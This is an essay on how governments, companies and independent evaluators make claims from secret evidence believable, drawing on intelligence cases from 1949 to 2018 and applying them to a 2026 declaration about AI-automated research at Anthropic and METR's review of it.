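US intelligence agencies' assessments of the origin of COVID-19 are the best-known public use of confidence ratings on secret evidence. In August 2021 the Director of National Intelligence released a short summary. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, judged with low confidence that the first infection most likely came from an animal. The FBI judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Three other agencies could not reach a conclusion.

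The Department of Energy, previously undecided, said with low confidence in early 2023 that it favored a laboratory origin for COVID-19. The CIA did the same in January 2025, after reviewing evidence it already had. That March, newspapers in Germany reported that the country's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95% in 2020.

The American statements were useful to the public because they showed that no agency believed it had decisive evidence for either explanation, and that agencies with access to similar classified information disagreed. A single government verdict would have hidden both facts.

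However, the wording left out how probable each agency thought its answer was. "Most likely" could mean 51% or 90%. An agency that moved from 49% to 51% could change sides without having learned much, and the public would hear of a new conclusion. The agencies also put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence ("with low confidence" followed by "most likely"), which ODNI tells analysts to avoid.

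In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline that the Energy Department now considered a laboratory leak the most likely origin of Covid-19, but mentioned the department's low confidence only in the article. The Associated Press put the CIA's low confidence in its headline in 2025. Both headlines were accurate, but someone who read only the Journal's would have been much surer of a leak than the department was. Editors would condense a declaration about AI in the same way, so its drafters should assume that the public will read one sentence and include the numerical confidence level in it.

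A June 2023 government report said that the FBI and the Energy Department both favoured a laboratory origin for COVID-19, but for different reasons. Such agreement can be stronger than agreement for the same reason, because one mistake is less likely to undermine both conclusions. But it can also mean that each agency found the other's evidence unconvincing. Readers couldn't tell which, because the reasons were classified. They would have the same problem if METR and a second reviewer both found that an acceleration was "likely" and neither could disclose its reasons.

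### Borrowed authority

Critics can object that this language makes a secret judgement sound like a measurement. "Moderate confidence" suggests that somebody followed a procedure to weigh the evidence, but outsiders can't check whether anybody did, or whether a different analyst would have chosen "low". The 2002 American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons also gave confidence levels without explaining them. An AI company could easily adopt the same vocabulary. It might then write "low confidence" on every finding that would oblige it to slow down, and outsiders couldn't show that the ratings were wrong.

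Outsiders can't check a confidence rating on its own, because no later event can prove that confidence was "moderate". A probability is more informative because outsiders can score it against the result, which they can't do with a word like "plausible". One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so a lower score is better. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A company that gives a 90% chance that its next model will pass a certain test scores 0.01 if the model passes and 0.81 if it fails.

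Secret forecasts can be scored too, if somebody keeps the records. Mandel and Alan Barnes published a 2014 study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in which analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their judgements. The analysts distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and were, if anything, underconfident. The public could learn this without seeing the underlying intelligence because a researcher had access to both the probabilities and the results.

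One declaration provides almost no track record, though. It would take about 36 separate forecasts, or 36 years at one declaration a year, to distinguish reliably between a company whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time and one whose 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time. A year would be enough if each quarterly report contained ten small forecasts at about 80% confidence, on matters such as the next model's score or the share of research tasks that agents complete. Forecasts that all depend on the same trend would count for less, because they would tend to be right or wrong together.

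Some questions never get a clear answer. Later data may show how fast Anthropic was improving in October 2026, but probably not how fast it would have improved without AI. For such questions, the most useful part of the American standard may be its rules on explaining judgements, which get less attention than its seven bands. ODNI asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, what evidence would change their judgement, to explain any change from earlier assessments, and to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. If Anthropic had followed those rules, a reader without access to secret evidence could have compared its August statement with its next one and asked for the reason behind any difference.

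### An experiment on AI declarations

Most work on probability words tests whether readers recover the number the writer had in mind. Nobody seems to have tested whether confidence language helps people distinguish true declarations about AI from false ones when the evidence is secret. Such a study would need cases with known answers, and AI companies have many in their files. For example, they know whether a model they were training in early 2025 went on to beat its predecessor by more than their staff expected.

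For each case, analysts would use the evidence available at the time to write two declarations: an ordinary announcement, and one that gives a probability, a confidence rating with reasons, and what would change the analysts' minds. Researchers would then show these to members of the public, journalists and legislative staff, giving only some readers the evidence. Each reader would say how likely the claim was to be true and whether it justified a costly new rule.

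If intelligence-style confidence language informs outsiders, people who read declarations that use it should believe the true claims more and the false ones less than people who read ordinary announcements. If the language only makes a declaration sound authoritative, they should believe both more, and the effect should be about as large when the evidence is missing. A test would have to include cases the analysts got wrong, because those are where undeserved trust does harm.

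If each reader judged one declaration, researchers would need about 780 readers for each of the four combinations, or about 3,100 in all, to detect a difference of ten percentage points between the format's effect with evidence and its effect without it. They could easily recruit that many members of the public but not that many legislative staff, so each staff member would have to judge several declarations. An outside reviewer should also choose the cases, since a company choosing its own might leave out the forecasts that embarrassed it.

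## How declarations on secret evidence fare at home

Governments have already put rougher versions of that test to the public by announcing alarming findings while keeping most of the evidence secret. The best-known examples concern a Soviet atomic test in 1949, Iraq's weapons in 2002 and a chemical attack in Syria in 2013. Later events showed that the claims about the Soviet Union and Syria were right and the claim about Iraq was wrong. Yet legislators voted for a war over Iraq and refused to take even a first step towards air strikes on Syria.

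### The Soviet atomic test, 1949

On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced in a statement of little more than 200 words that the US government had evidence of a recent "atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union (Truman Library, 1949). He added that his government had always expected other countries to develop atomic energy, and he called for international control of it. He didn't describe the evidence or give the date of the explosion.

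The evidence was radioactive debris, as the historian William Burr explains in a collection of declassified documents (Burr (2009)). On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch debris from a nuclear test, and technicians then found radioactivity on them. The Air Force's detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, so a sceptic had good reason to expect another false alarm. On 9 September the CIA's director reported unusual contamination over the North Pacific to Truman. The director's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, but he was uncertain of the cause, according to Burr (2019).

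Over the next two weeks several organisations checked the finding, some with their own samples. The contractor Tracerlab analysed debris from further flights, and the Air Force sent some to the Los Alamos laboratory for a separate analysis. Britain sent up its own planes after the Americans warned that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland. The US Navy had been secretly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April, and found traces there too. A panel led by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, then reviewed the Air Force's analysis. The panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, endorsed the conclusion three days before Truman spoke.

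Truman and some of his officials had been very sceptical that the Soviets could already have a bomb, according to the popular history site HistoryCentral. His phrase "atomic explosion" left room for an accident at a nuclear plant, but correspondents took it to mean a bomb. Papers Past's *Russians Have Bomb*, a newspaper report from the next day, notes that the British and Canadian governments made simultaneous announcements. It also quotes the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as saying that any atomic explosion in Russia must have come from a bomb.

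When Congress's atomic energy committee questioned the CIA's director in October, its members complained that his agency had failed to predict the test. The agency's analysts had called mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and had repeated that estimate three days before Truman's announcement. One senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The Soviet government never acknowledged the test, but it tried to give the impression that it had had the bomb since 1947, which gave people little reason to doubt Truman.

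Even Truman wasn't convinced that the Soviets had a working bomb. He told a reporter so in January 1953, a few days after leaving office, when the Soviets had already tested three.

The government kept its detection methods secret from the public for many years, although the Soviets soon learned them from spies at the British Embassy. Americans had to take Truman's word about the Soviet bomb, which was easier because he had little to gain by inventing it. His announcement revealed that the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly and that his intelligence agencies had made a mistake. He also asked for no money or troops that day, though his officials used the Soviet bomb the following spring to argue for a huge increase in military spending.

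### Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

American intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons on 1 October 2002, about three weeks after senators asked for one. Three days later the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The agencies concluded in both documents that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the public paper sounded much more certain.

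| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Iraq had continued its weapons programmes | "We judge" that it had | Presented as a fact |
| Imported aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thought they were probably not for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists disagreed with the majority, with no agency named |
| Small unmanned aircraft | Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq meant them mainly for spreading germs or chemicals | No sign of the disagreement |
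| Biological weapons | A key judgement listed ways of delivering them | The same judgement, with a mention of possible use against the United States |

The identity of the unnamed specialists matters because the Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A reader who knew that these experts doubted the centrifuge claim would have found the majority view much less convincing.

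Nobody outside the intelligence agencies had checked these conclusions before Congress voted to authorise force later in October, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. United Nations inspectors had been out of Iraq since 1998. After they returned, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

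Members of Congress had access to the classified estimate, including the dissents, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, read the full estimate and voted against the war. Giving a legislature access to secret evidence on AI would similarly achieve little if its members relied on the summary.

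In Britain, Tony Blair's government published its own dossier in September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares agreed assessments for British ministers, had described the intelligence in March 2002 as "sporadic and patchy". Blair told the House of Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The dossier included a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this probably meant short-range battlefield weapons. In March 2003 the Commons approved the war by 412 to 149.

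After the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Two inquiries reported in July 2004. One, by the Senate's intelligence committee, found that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence. It also found that removing the caveats from the public paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to people who couldn't see the classified version.

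These were separate failures. If the CIA had published every caveat and named every dissenting agency, readers would have had better reasons to doubt the central claim, but it would still have been false. The committee traced part of the mistake to "layering", in which analysts based new judgements on older ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, an analyst might think it 80% likely that a factory makes a chemical, and 80% likely that the chemical, if made there, is for weapons. The chance that the factory makes the chemical for weapons is then 64%, but an analyst who treats the first judgement as settled will report 80%.

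The British inquiry, led by the former senior civil servant Robin Butler, found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear and that leaving out the JIC's warnings about the intelligence's limits was a serious weakness. Blair's language may also have led readers to think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. Butler thought there was a strong case for choosing a JIC chairman who was "demonstrably beyond influence", probably someone in the last job of their career. AI companies could apply the same idea when choosing who signs their declarations, since an employee who still holds company shares has a financial interest that could influence them.

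### The chemical attack in Syria, 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Eight days later the British government published a short letter from Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, with a one-page assessment attached. In the committee's *Syria* (2013), Day wrote that it was "highly likely" that the Syrian regime was responsible. The committee had high confidence in everything except the regime's precise motive.

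The committee argued largely by elimination. Videos and reports from the area left little doubt that a chemical attack had taken place. The committee judged that the opposition could not have carried out an attack on that scale, and that the regime had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before. Outsiders could follow this reasoning and check part of it. Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), Parliament's record of the debate, shows Prime Minister David Cameron citing 95 videos and a report from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières that three hospitals had received about 3,600 patients in three hours. But outsiders largely had to trust the committee's claim that the opposition had no chemical weapons.

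Day also mentioned a "limited but growing body of intelligence" against the regime, some of it so sensitive that he said only that Cameron had seen it. CBW Events (2013), a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records a minister similarly telling Parliament earlier that summer, on 1 July, that details of samples could not be published if that might endanger sources.

The committee had asked outside experts whether the attack could have been faked or staged by the opposition. It also agreed with American intelligence, but the two had worked together, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than Britain's separate air samples had been in 1949. A United Nations team was already in Damascus with a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

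Cameron said that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode", and he tried to avoid repeating Blair's mistakes. He told MPs that he was not relying on secret intelligence that only he had seen, and that "this is a judgment". He admitted that no one could be 100% certain who was responsible. He also promised that Britain would take no direct military action until the inspectors had reported, the Security Council had considered the matter and the Commons had voted again.

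MPs still defeated his motion by 285 votes to 272, as UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013) records. It would have passed if seven MPs had switched sides. A YouGov poll that week found that about twice as many Britons opposed missile strikes as supported them.

SIPRI (2013), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that MPs had concerns in the debate other than whether to believe the intelligence. The government's legal argument seemed confused. The government also hadn't explained how military action would deter further attacks or what might happen afterwards. And MPs didn't understand why they had to vote a few days before the inspectors' interim findings.

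Doubts about the evidence still played some part. Labour's amendment, which lost by 332 votes to 220, would have required compelling evidence that the regime was responsible. One MP told Cameron that his willingness to get involved in Syria long before the attack was affecting how people judged his case. Another asked why the regime would do something apparently so illogical. The Independent's *Beyond reasonable doubt?* raised the same question, since United Nations inspectors were staying about a dozen miles away and the regime's forces were already advancing with conventional weapons. The JIC had admitted it was less sure of the motive, and critics could use this to attack the whole case.

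Some people who believed the claim disliked how governments had presented it. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert who supported a limited strike, thought a Syrian unit had probably carried out the attack. In Arms Control Wonk's *Disappointing Syria Documents* (2013), he complained that the British and American papers together offered little more than 2,000 words and a map, and didn't name the military unit involved. He wanted both governments to release satellite images and intercepted messages, because amateurs online were publishing more detailed analysis. The U.S. Government gave Congress its classified assessments and told the public that it had to protect "sources and methods". Its public summary counted 1,429 dead, about four times the JIC's minimum of 350, and readers couldn't tell why the figures differed.

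The United Nations team reported on 16 September, 18 days after the vote. It found clear and convincing evidence that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had hit the area. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of the weapons and their ingredients. In 2014 United Nations human rights investigators concluded that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. Later evidence therefore supported the JIC's judgement, although MPs could not have learned who was to blame from the inspectors' report alone.

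### How people weigh secret information

None of these cases shows whether secrecy itself made people more or less willing to believe a claim. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments. It proposed that people use a mental shortcut, or heuristic, of taking secrecy as a sign of quality.

In the first experiment, people read favourable and unfavourable information about foreign political candidates and said whether they would recommend supporting them. The researchers varied which kind of information they described as secret, and both kinds had more influence when described that way. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average recommendation was 3.01 when the favourable information was described as secret and 2.53 when the unfavourable information was.

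The other experiments used real government documents. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier 2013) reproduces the researchers' description of them. In one, participants read two 1995 policy papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on stopping a sale of fighter jets. The researchers picked one at random to describe as formerly classified, and most participants thought that one was more accurate and better reasoned. In the last experiment, participants read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who thought it had been secret rated it more useful and accurate, and judged the National Security Council's decisions based on it to be wiser.

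Secrecy had a modest effect on perceived quality. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives average ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, a gap of about 5% of the scale's length. The gap in the first experiment was 12% of its scale, but that experiment measured recommendations about a candidate, so the two aren't directly comparable. One of the experiments used only 56 students from a single American university.

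People may also have had sensible reasons for their answers. Readers of Schneier's post pointed out that officials can be franker in a memo they expect to stay secret than in one they write for publication. The researchers accept that secret information is sometimes better, but it would be a mistake to assume this when the "secret" label is no evidence of quality.

A bigger problem for applying the result to AI is that the participants read the documents, and the label changed how they rated the argument they had read. Someone who hears that METR relied on redacted evidence has no argument to rate, so the experiments only indirectly support the idea that the redactions made METR's conclusion more impressive.

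Selective disclosure is a closer match to a declaration with a redacted summary, since both give a little detail and hint at much more. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments to study what happens when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret about military action. Such disclosures can raise public support for using force, because people infer that the action will succeed. Austin Carson, who studies secrecy at the University of Chicago, makes a related point when he compares the American case for war in Iraq to theatre.

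No direct replication of the secrecy heuristic seems to have been published, and several other results count against it or limit it. An older laboratory experiment with 90 people found that secret information reinforced an opinion no better than information anyone could pass on. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents generally disliked governments negotiating in secret. They were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Myrick's three survey experiments on covert operations, in *Why So Secretive?*, found that the public cared more about whether an operation succeeded than whether the government had kept it secret.

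This suggests that a company's reason for withholding evidence affects how people react. Anthropic gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for its redactions. If those experiments carry over to companies, the public would probably accept the safety reason more readily. In experiments on personal secrets, people who refused to answer an embarrassing question often made a worse impression than people who admitted to something questionable, so companies that withhold evidence may face a similar risk.

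Whether people believe an accusation also depends on who makes it. Chaudoin and Lim surveyed people in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia about an accusation that Russia had broken international law. The accusation persuaded some groups when it came from the International Criminal Court. An identical one from the United States failed to persuade people and often backfired, because they didn't consider the United States a credible accuser. Better drafting wouldn't have fixed this. A government's handling of earlier secrets may also affect its credibility. Maxey and Butler (2025) argue in *Documents and democracy* that leaders who abuse classified documents weaken public trust.

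### How people received the findings about AI

The AI companies' claims had a fairly trusting reception even before METR reported. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. ABC News asked two academics about the trend in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said that Anthropic's charts showed AI research moving closer to full autonomy, and that this was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that researchers had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thought earlier attempts to use models to improve AI had brought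 minor gains without big creative leaps.

They disagreed about what the trend meant, and neither is quoted as disputing Anthropic's measurements. People who fear rapid AI progress have little reason to question a company that reports it, and people who think the process is ordinary can accept the figure without alarm. Both groups could therefore leave an exaggerated figure unchallenged.

Newspapers presented METR's November finding as the work of an outsider, which made it more credible. In a report carried by KSL, the Associated Press opens by attributing the doubled pace to "an independent monitoring group" and calls the findings significant because most information about AI's risks has come from the companies themselves. It mentions the redactions about halfway through. It also contrasts the acceleration with Dario Amodei's call to slow down, so readers might remember the suggestion of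 hypocrisy better than the confidence interval.

The clearest political responses have been requests for evidence, such as the calls for Congress to see METR's unredacted report and Representative Lori Trahan's proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act. Legislators can support either without deciding whether Anthropic's pace has doubled. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to regulate themselves on safety, so it has not asked the public to make sacrifices because of the findings. Nobody knows yet whether the findings would persuade legislators to vote for a real restriction.

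Investors' reactions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic had no public share price when METR published because it was still preparing its share sale. Once the shares traded, the finding could also affect their price in opposite ways, since investors who believed it might expect better products and higher revenue but also stricter regulation. If the price barely moved, investors might have disbelieved the finding, already known about it, or expected the good and bad effects to cancel out.

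Amazon and Google already owned stakes in Anthropic and were publicly traded, but their other businesses are so large that their share prices could easily fail to show a change in Anthropic's prospects. Market prices would be more informative if traders could bet on a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic would declare by the end of the year that it had crossed its threshold. Even then, the price would mostly reflect what traders expected Anthropic to announce.

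Polls suggest that a declaration would start with little public trust. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Just over half of the AI experts Pew surveyed gave the same answers. The public therefore had no obvious reason to prefer a government's declaration to a company's.

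Poll results depend on how the question is worded. In spring 2025, Pew asked Americans whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% did while 47% didn't. About 54% of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats. With a Republican in the White House, that gap may reflect views of the president as much as views of regulators' skill, and it could reverse under a Democrat.

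In 2025 Gallup asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety, allowing more than one answer. About seven in ten chose independent experts, about half chose the government, and fewer than four in ten chose the company that made the system. This is encouraging for METR, but respondents were judging independence in the abstract and may never have heard of an evaluator that depends on companies for access.

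All these surveys came before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so trust may have changed considerably since. They also asked about developing, regulating and testing AI. Someone who doesn't trust a company to act responsibly may still believe it when it admits something alarming, because the admission seems to go against its interest.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ in at least four ways that could explain their reception.

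| | Soviet test, 1949 | Iraq, 2002–2003 | Syria, 2013 | METR on Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early independent confirmation | Separate British and Navy samples | None before Congress voted | Videos and hospital reports, but no separate finding of who was responsible | METR's own analysis, mostly of Anthropic's data |
| Speaker's interest | The news embarrassed Truman's government | Both governments were making a case for action | Some MPs thought Cameron already wanted to intervene | Little for METR to gain; Anthropic was about to sell shares |
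| What the audience had to accept | Nothing immediate | A war | A step towards air strikes | Nothing so far |
| Memory of earlier failures | Little public memory of similar claims | Analysts had missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 | Iraq | Anthropic's August report understated its pace |
| Reception | Widely believed | Legislatures approved war | Motion narrowly defeated | Widely reported, with no vote yet |
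| What proved true | True | False | True | Not yet known |

Independent confirmation matters most, because it makes a claim more likely to be true as well as easier to believe. The speaker's interest also matters, since someone who gains from a claim is more likely to make it falsely. How much people would have to give up to act on a claim affects how sure they need to be, but not whether the claim is true.

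Suppose that acting on a false claim would do harm C, and that failing to act on a true one would do harm L. If the claim has probability p of being true, acting does less expected harm when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a mistaken air strike would be four times as bad as wrongly doing nothing, an MP should want to be at least 80% sure before voting for one. If it would be nine times as bad, the figure rises to 90%. On today's British scale, "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%. Two MPs could therefore have believed Day's letter completely and still voted on opposite sides. Similarly, people who accept METR's finding when doing so has no consequences for them may ask for much stronger evidence once a legislature proposes to limit the training of new models.

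Past mistakes can bias later judgments in either direction. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than Western analysts had thought, and the analysts were determined not to underestimate it again. That probably helped them overestimate it in 2002. That mistake then made it harder for Britain to accept a true claim about Syria. METR's finding that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration could similarly make readers too willing to believe that any published figure is too low.

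The AI industry has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. Critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February, but people who remember the episode may be slower to accept a company's claim that publishing evidence would be dangerous.

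These cases can't prove a rule. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the three completed cases cover at most three of them. Truman had strong confirmation, an embarrassing message and no need to ask for much, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most. The country, decade and kind of weapon also changed each time. These cases are famous partly because they led to wars, a lost vote or a new nuclear rival, and far fewer historians study routine announcements that people correctly believed or ignored.

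A larger collection of cases would provide better evidence. Governments have publicly blamed foreign states for dozens of cyberattacks, often while keeping the evidence secret, and later court documents sometimes reveal much more of it. In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, and some security researchers doubted it. In 2018, the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer and published a detailed account of its evidence. Researchers could collect every such accusation over a set period and record who had confirmed it, what the accusing government stood to gain and what it asked people to accept. They should record these details before looking at how the public reacted, so that the reaction doesn't influence how they describe each case.

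If 70% of independently confirmed accusations won wide acceptance and only 40% of the others did, researchers would need about 42 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even with that many cases, the comparison could overstate how persuasive independent checks are, because governments might invite them mainly when their evidence was already strong. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the factors at random. Researchers could write 16 versions of one AI declaration, covering every combination of the four factors, and show each of 2,000 people a single version. Each factor would be present for about 1,000 readers and absent for the rest, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly six percentage points in how many believed the declaration.

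## Whether allies accept a finding they cannot inspect

An allied government that doubts a declaration can do more than a sceptical citizen, because it can ask to see the evidence and may have its own spies and scientists. If the United States announced that AI now did most of the research at one of its companies, it would probably want Britain, France and Japan to agree, since limits on training new models would achieve little if only one country applied them. The United States would have to decide how much of the evidence to show them.

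Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe a disclosure dilemma, in which a state may lose its source if it shows its evidence but may not be believed if it hides it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that revealed mass graves, and Serbian leaders learned from them which graves to destroy. A state faces this dilemma only if it would both gain from persuading others and suffer from wide publication.

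Companies' secrets create the same problem. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal what its shipyards paid for materials, saying disclosure would hurt them commercially. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting the shipyards or withholding figures that would have proved the EU's case. An American finding about AI research automation could involve both an intelligence agency's sources and a company's training methods, so each would have a reason to refuse to share evidence.

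Carnegie and Carson think that removing the sensitive details from intelligence before sharing it usually fails. Other governments often need those details to check the claim, and the state making the claim almost always has a stake in the outcome. Showing everything to a few close allies doesn't solve the problem either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear site but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act on it.

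### Nuclear intelligence and the IAEA

Carnegie and Carson propose giving sensitive evidence to an international body that can keep it secret, have its own experts check it, and publish only the conclusion. Their main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book, describes how the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the agency to start accepting intelligence from members about each other in the early 1990s. Until then, it had mainly verified what members reported about themselves.

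For *Nuclear Proliferation*, the book's chapter on the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence states gave the agency and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation. They compared the periods before and after the agency got better at protecting secrets, and found that the improvement led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

This is good evidence that states share more when they trust the recipient to keep a secret, but weaker evidence that the sharing reduced the number of suspected facilities. Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible. It could also have led some countries to abandon nuclear projects for other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate that effect from the effect of sharing.

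States also choose what to share. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than anyone else, and according to *Briefly Noted* this has led the agency to look harder at countries such as Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. The overall picture may be lopsided even if every item the agency receives is true. An AI agency that relied on American intelligence might similarly learn a lot about Chinese laboratories and very little about American ones.

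Poor evidence is another danger. When the Associated Press published a document in 2012 about suspected nuclear weapons work, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) objected that nobody knew enough about the document for it to support the claim. It also noted that material from third parties had become central to the IAEA's work. A passage quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* calls for formal rules on how the agency handles intelligence, and notes that a state accused under the chemical weapons treaty can present a defence. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

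The IAEA's secrecy has worked without being perfect. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states to hack into some of its systems, but still found them useful because they kept everyone else out. That would be much less reassuring for AI, because the few states that could break in include the ones with laboratories able to use a stolen training method. A company would therefore want an international body to hold totals and test results, and to examine methods only on the company's premises.

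### De Gaulle and the photographs of Cuba, 1962

On 22 October 1962 Dean Acheson, President Kennedy's envoy, told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Sherman Kent waited outside with the photographic evidence. De Gaulle said he needed no such evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent a man of Acheson's eminence to mislead him, according to Acheson's account as relayed in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972).

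People often leave out that de Gaulle then let Kent in and studied some of the pictures through a reading glass. He had given his answer before seeing them. The French minutes, translated in the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), record him saying that France could not object to a threatened country defending itself. He called Kennedy's message a notification, not a consultation, because the president had already decided on a blockade. Believing Kennedy therefore required little of France, although de Gaulle expected the Soviets to respond in Berlin.

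Even people who saw the photographs had to trust the Americans. Kent points out that only trained interpreters could recognise the missile sites, where an amateur saw long tanks, trucks and a cleared field. Acheson himself had needed help, and the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14* describes CIA officers taking him through the full story of the build-up on the flight to Europe. A French minister shown the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models would be in much the same position without an expert who could say what the tests measured.

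Journalists were harder to persuade than presidents. Almost all the British papers were sceptical the next morning, and André Fontaine wrote in Le Monde that American intelligence sometimes made mistakes. The CIA then released photographs with the locations removed. Fontaine told Kent he was prepared to believe him because Fidel Castro had publicly complained about American planes over Cuba, so a hostile government had confirmed part of the American story. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, saw the photographs and seemed impressed, but still suggested to his parliament that neutral countries inspect the sites.

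The allies believed Kennedy even though the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 had given them reason to doubt him. Acheson recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the invasion "really shattered the Europeans". In a 1963 memorandum quoted by Carnegie and Carson, the CIA complained that because the evidence had been published, the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

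### Powell at the United Nations, 2003

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, disclosed far more to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played intercepted telephone calls and showed satellite photographs to support his government's claims about Iraq's weapons. Governments reacted according to their existing loyalties. Ten that were waiting to join NATO praised his "compelling evidence" the same day, reportedly in a statement prepared before he spoke. France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, proposed sending more inspectors, and Germany, Russia and China also wanted inspections to continue. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a new resolution because they didn't have the votes.

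International experts checked some of the American evidence and rejected it. Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, told the Council that trucks in one of Powell's satellite pictures might have been there for routine reasons. The United States had also given the IAEA documents that seemed to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts found within weeks that the documents were not authentic, and its director said so publicly on 7 March. Carnegie and Carson's remedy had worked as intended, but the United States still invaded. An international body can tell other governments whether to believe secret evidence, but it can't make the state that supplied the evidence wait for its findings.

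Powell had himself relied on an ally's evidence that his own government could not inspect. His claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mostly from an Iraqi refugee in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence passed on reports of what Curveball said but did not let the CIA question him until 2004, a year after the invasion. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up. Close allies can therefore repeat one another's errors, which may look to the public like independent agreement.

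### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Eight days later the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. The French government's spokesman at first said France would wait for proof. On 15 March, after further talks with Britain, France joined Germany and the United States in a statement that there was no plausible alternative explanation. Britain shared unusually detailed intelligence with its allies, and on 26 March more than 20 countries announced they would expel over 100 Russian officials between them.

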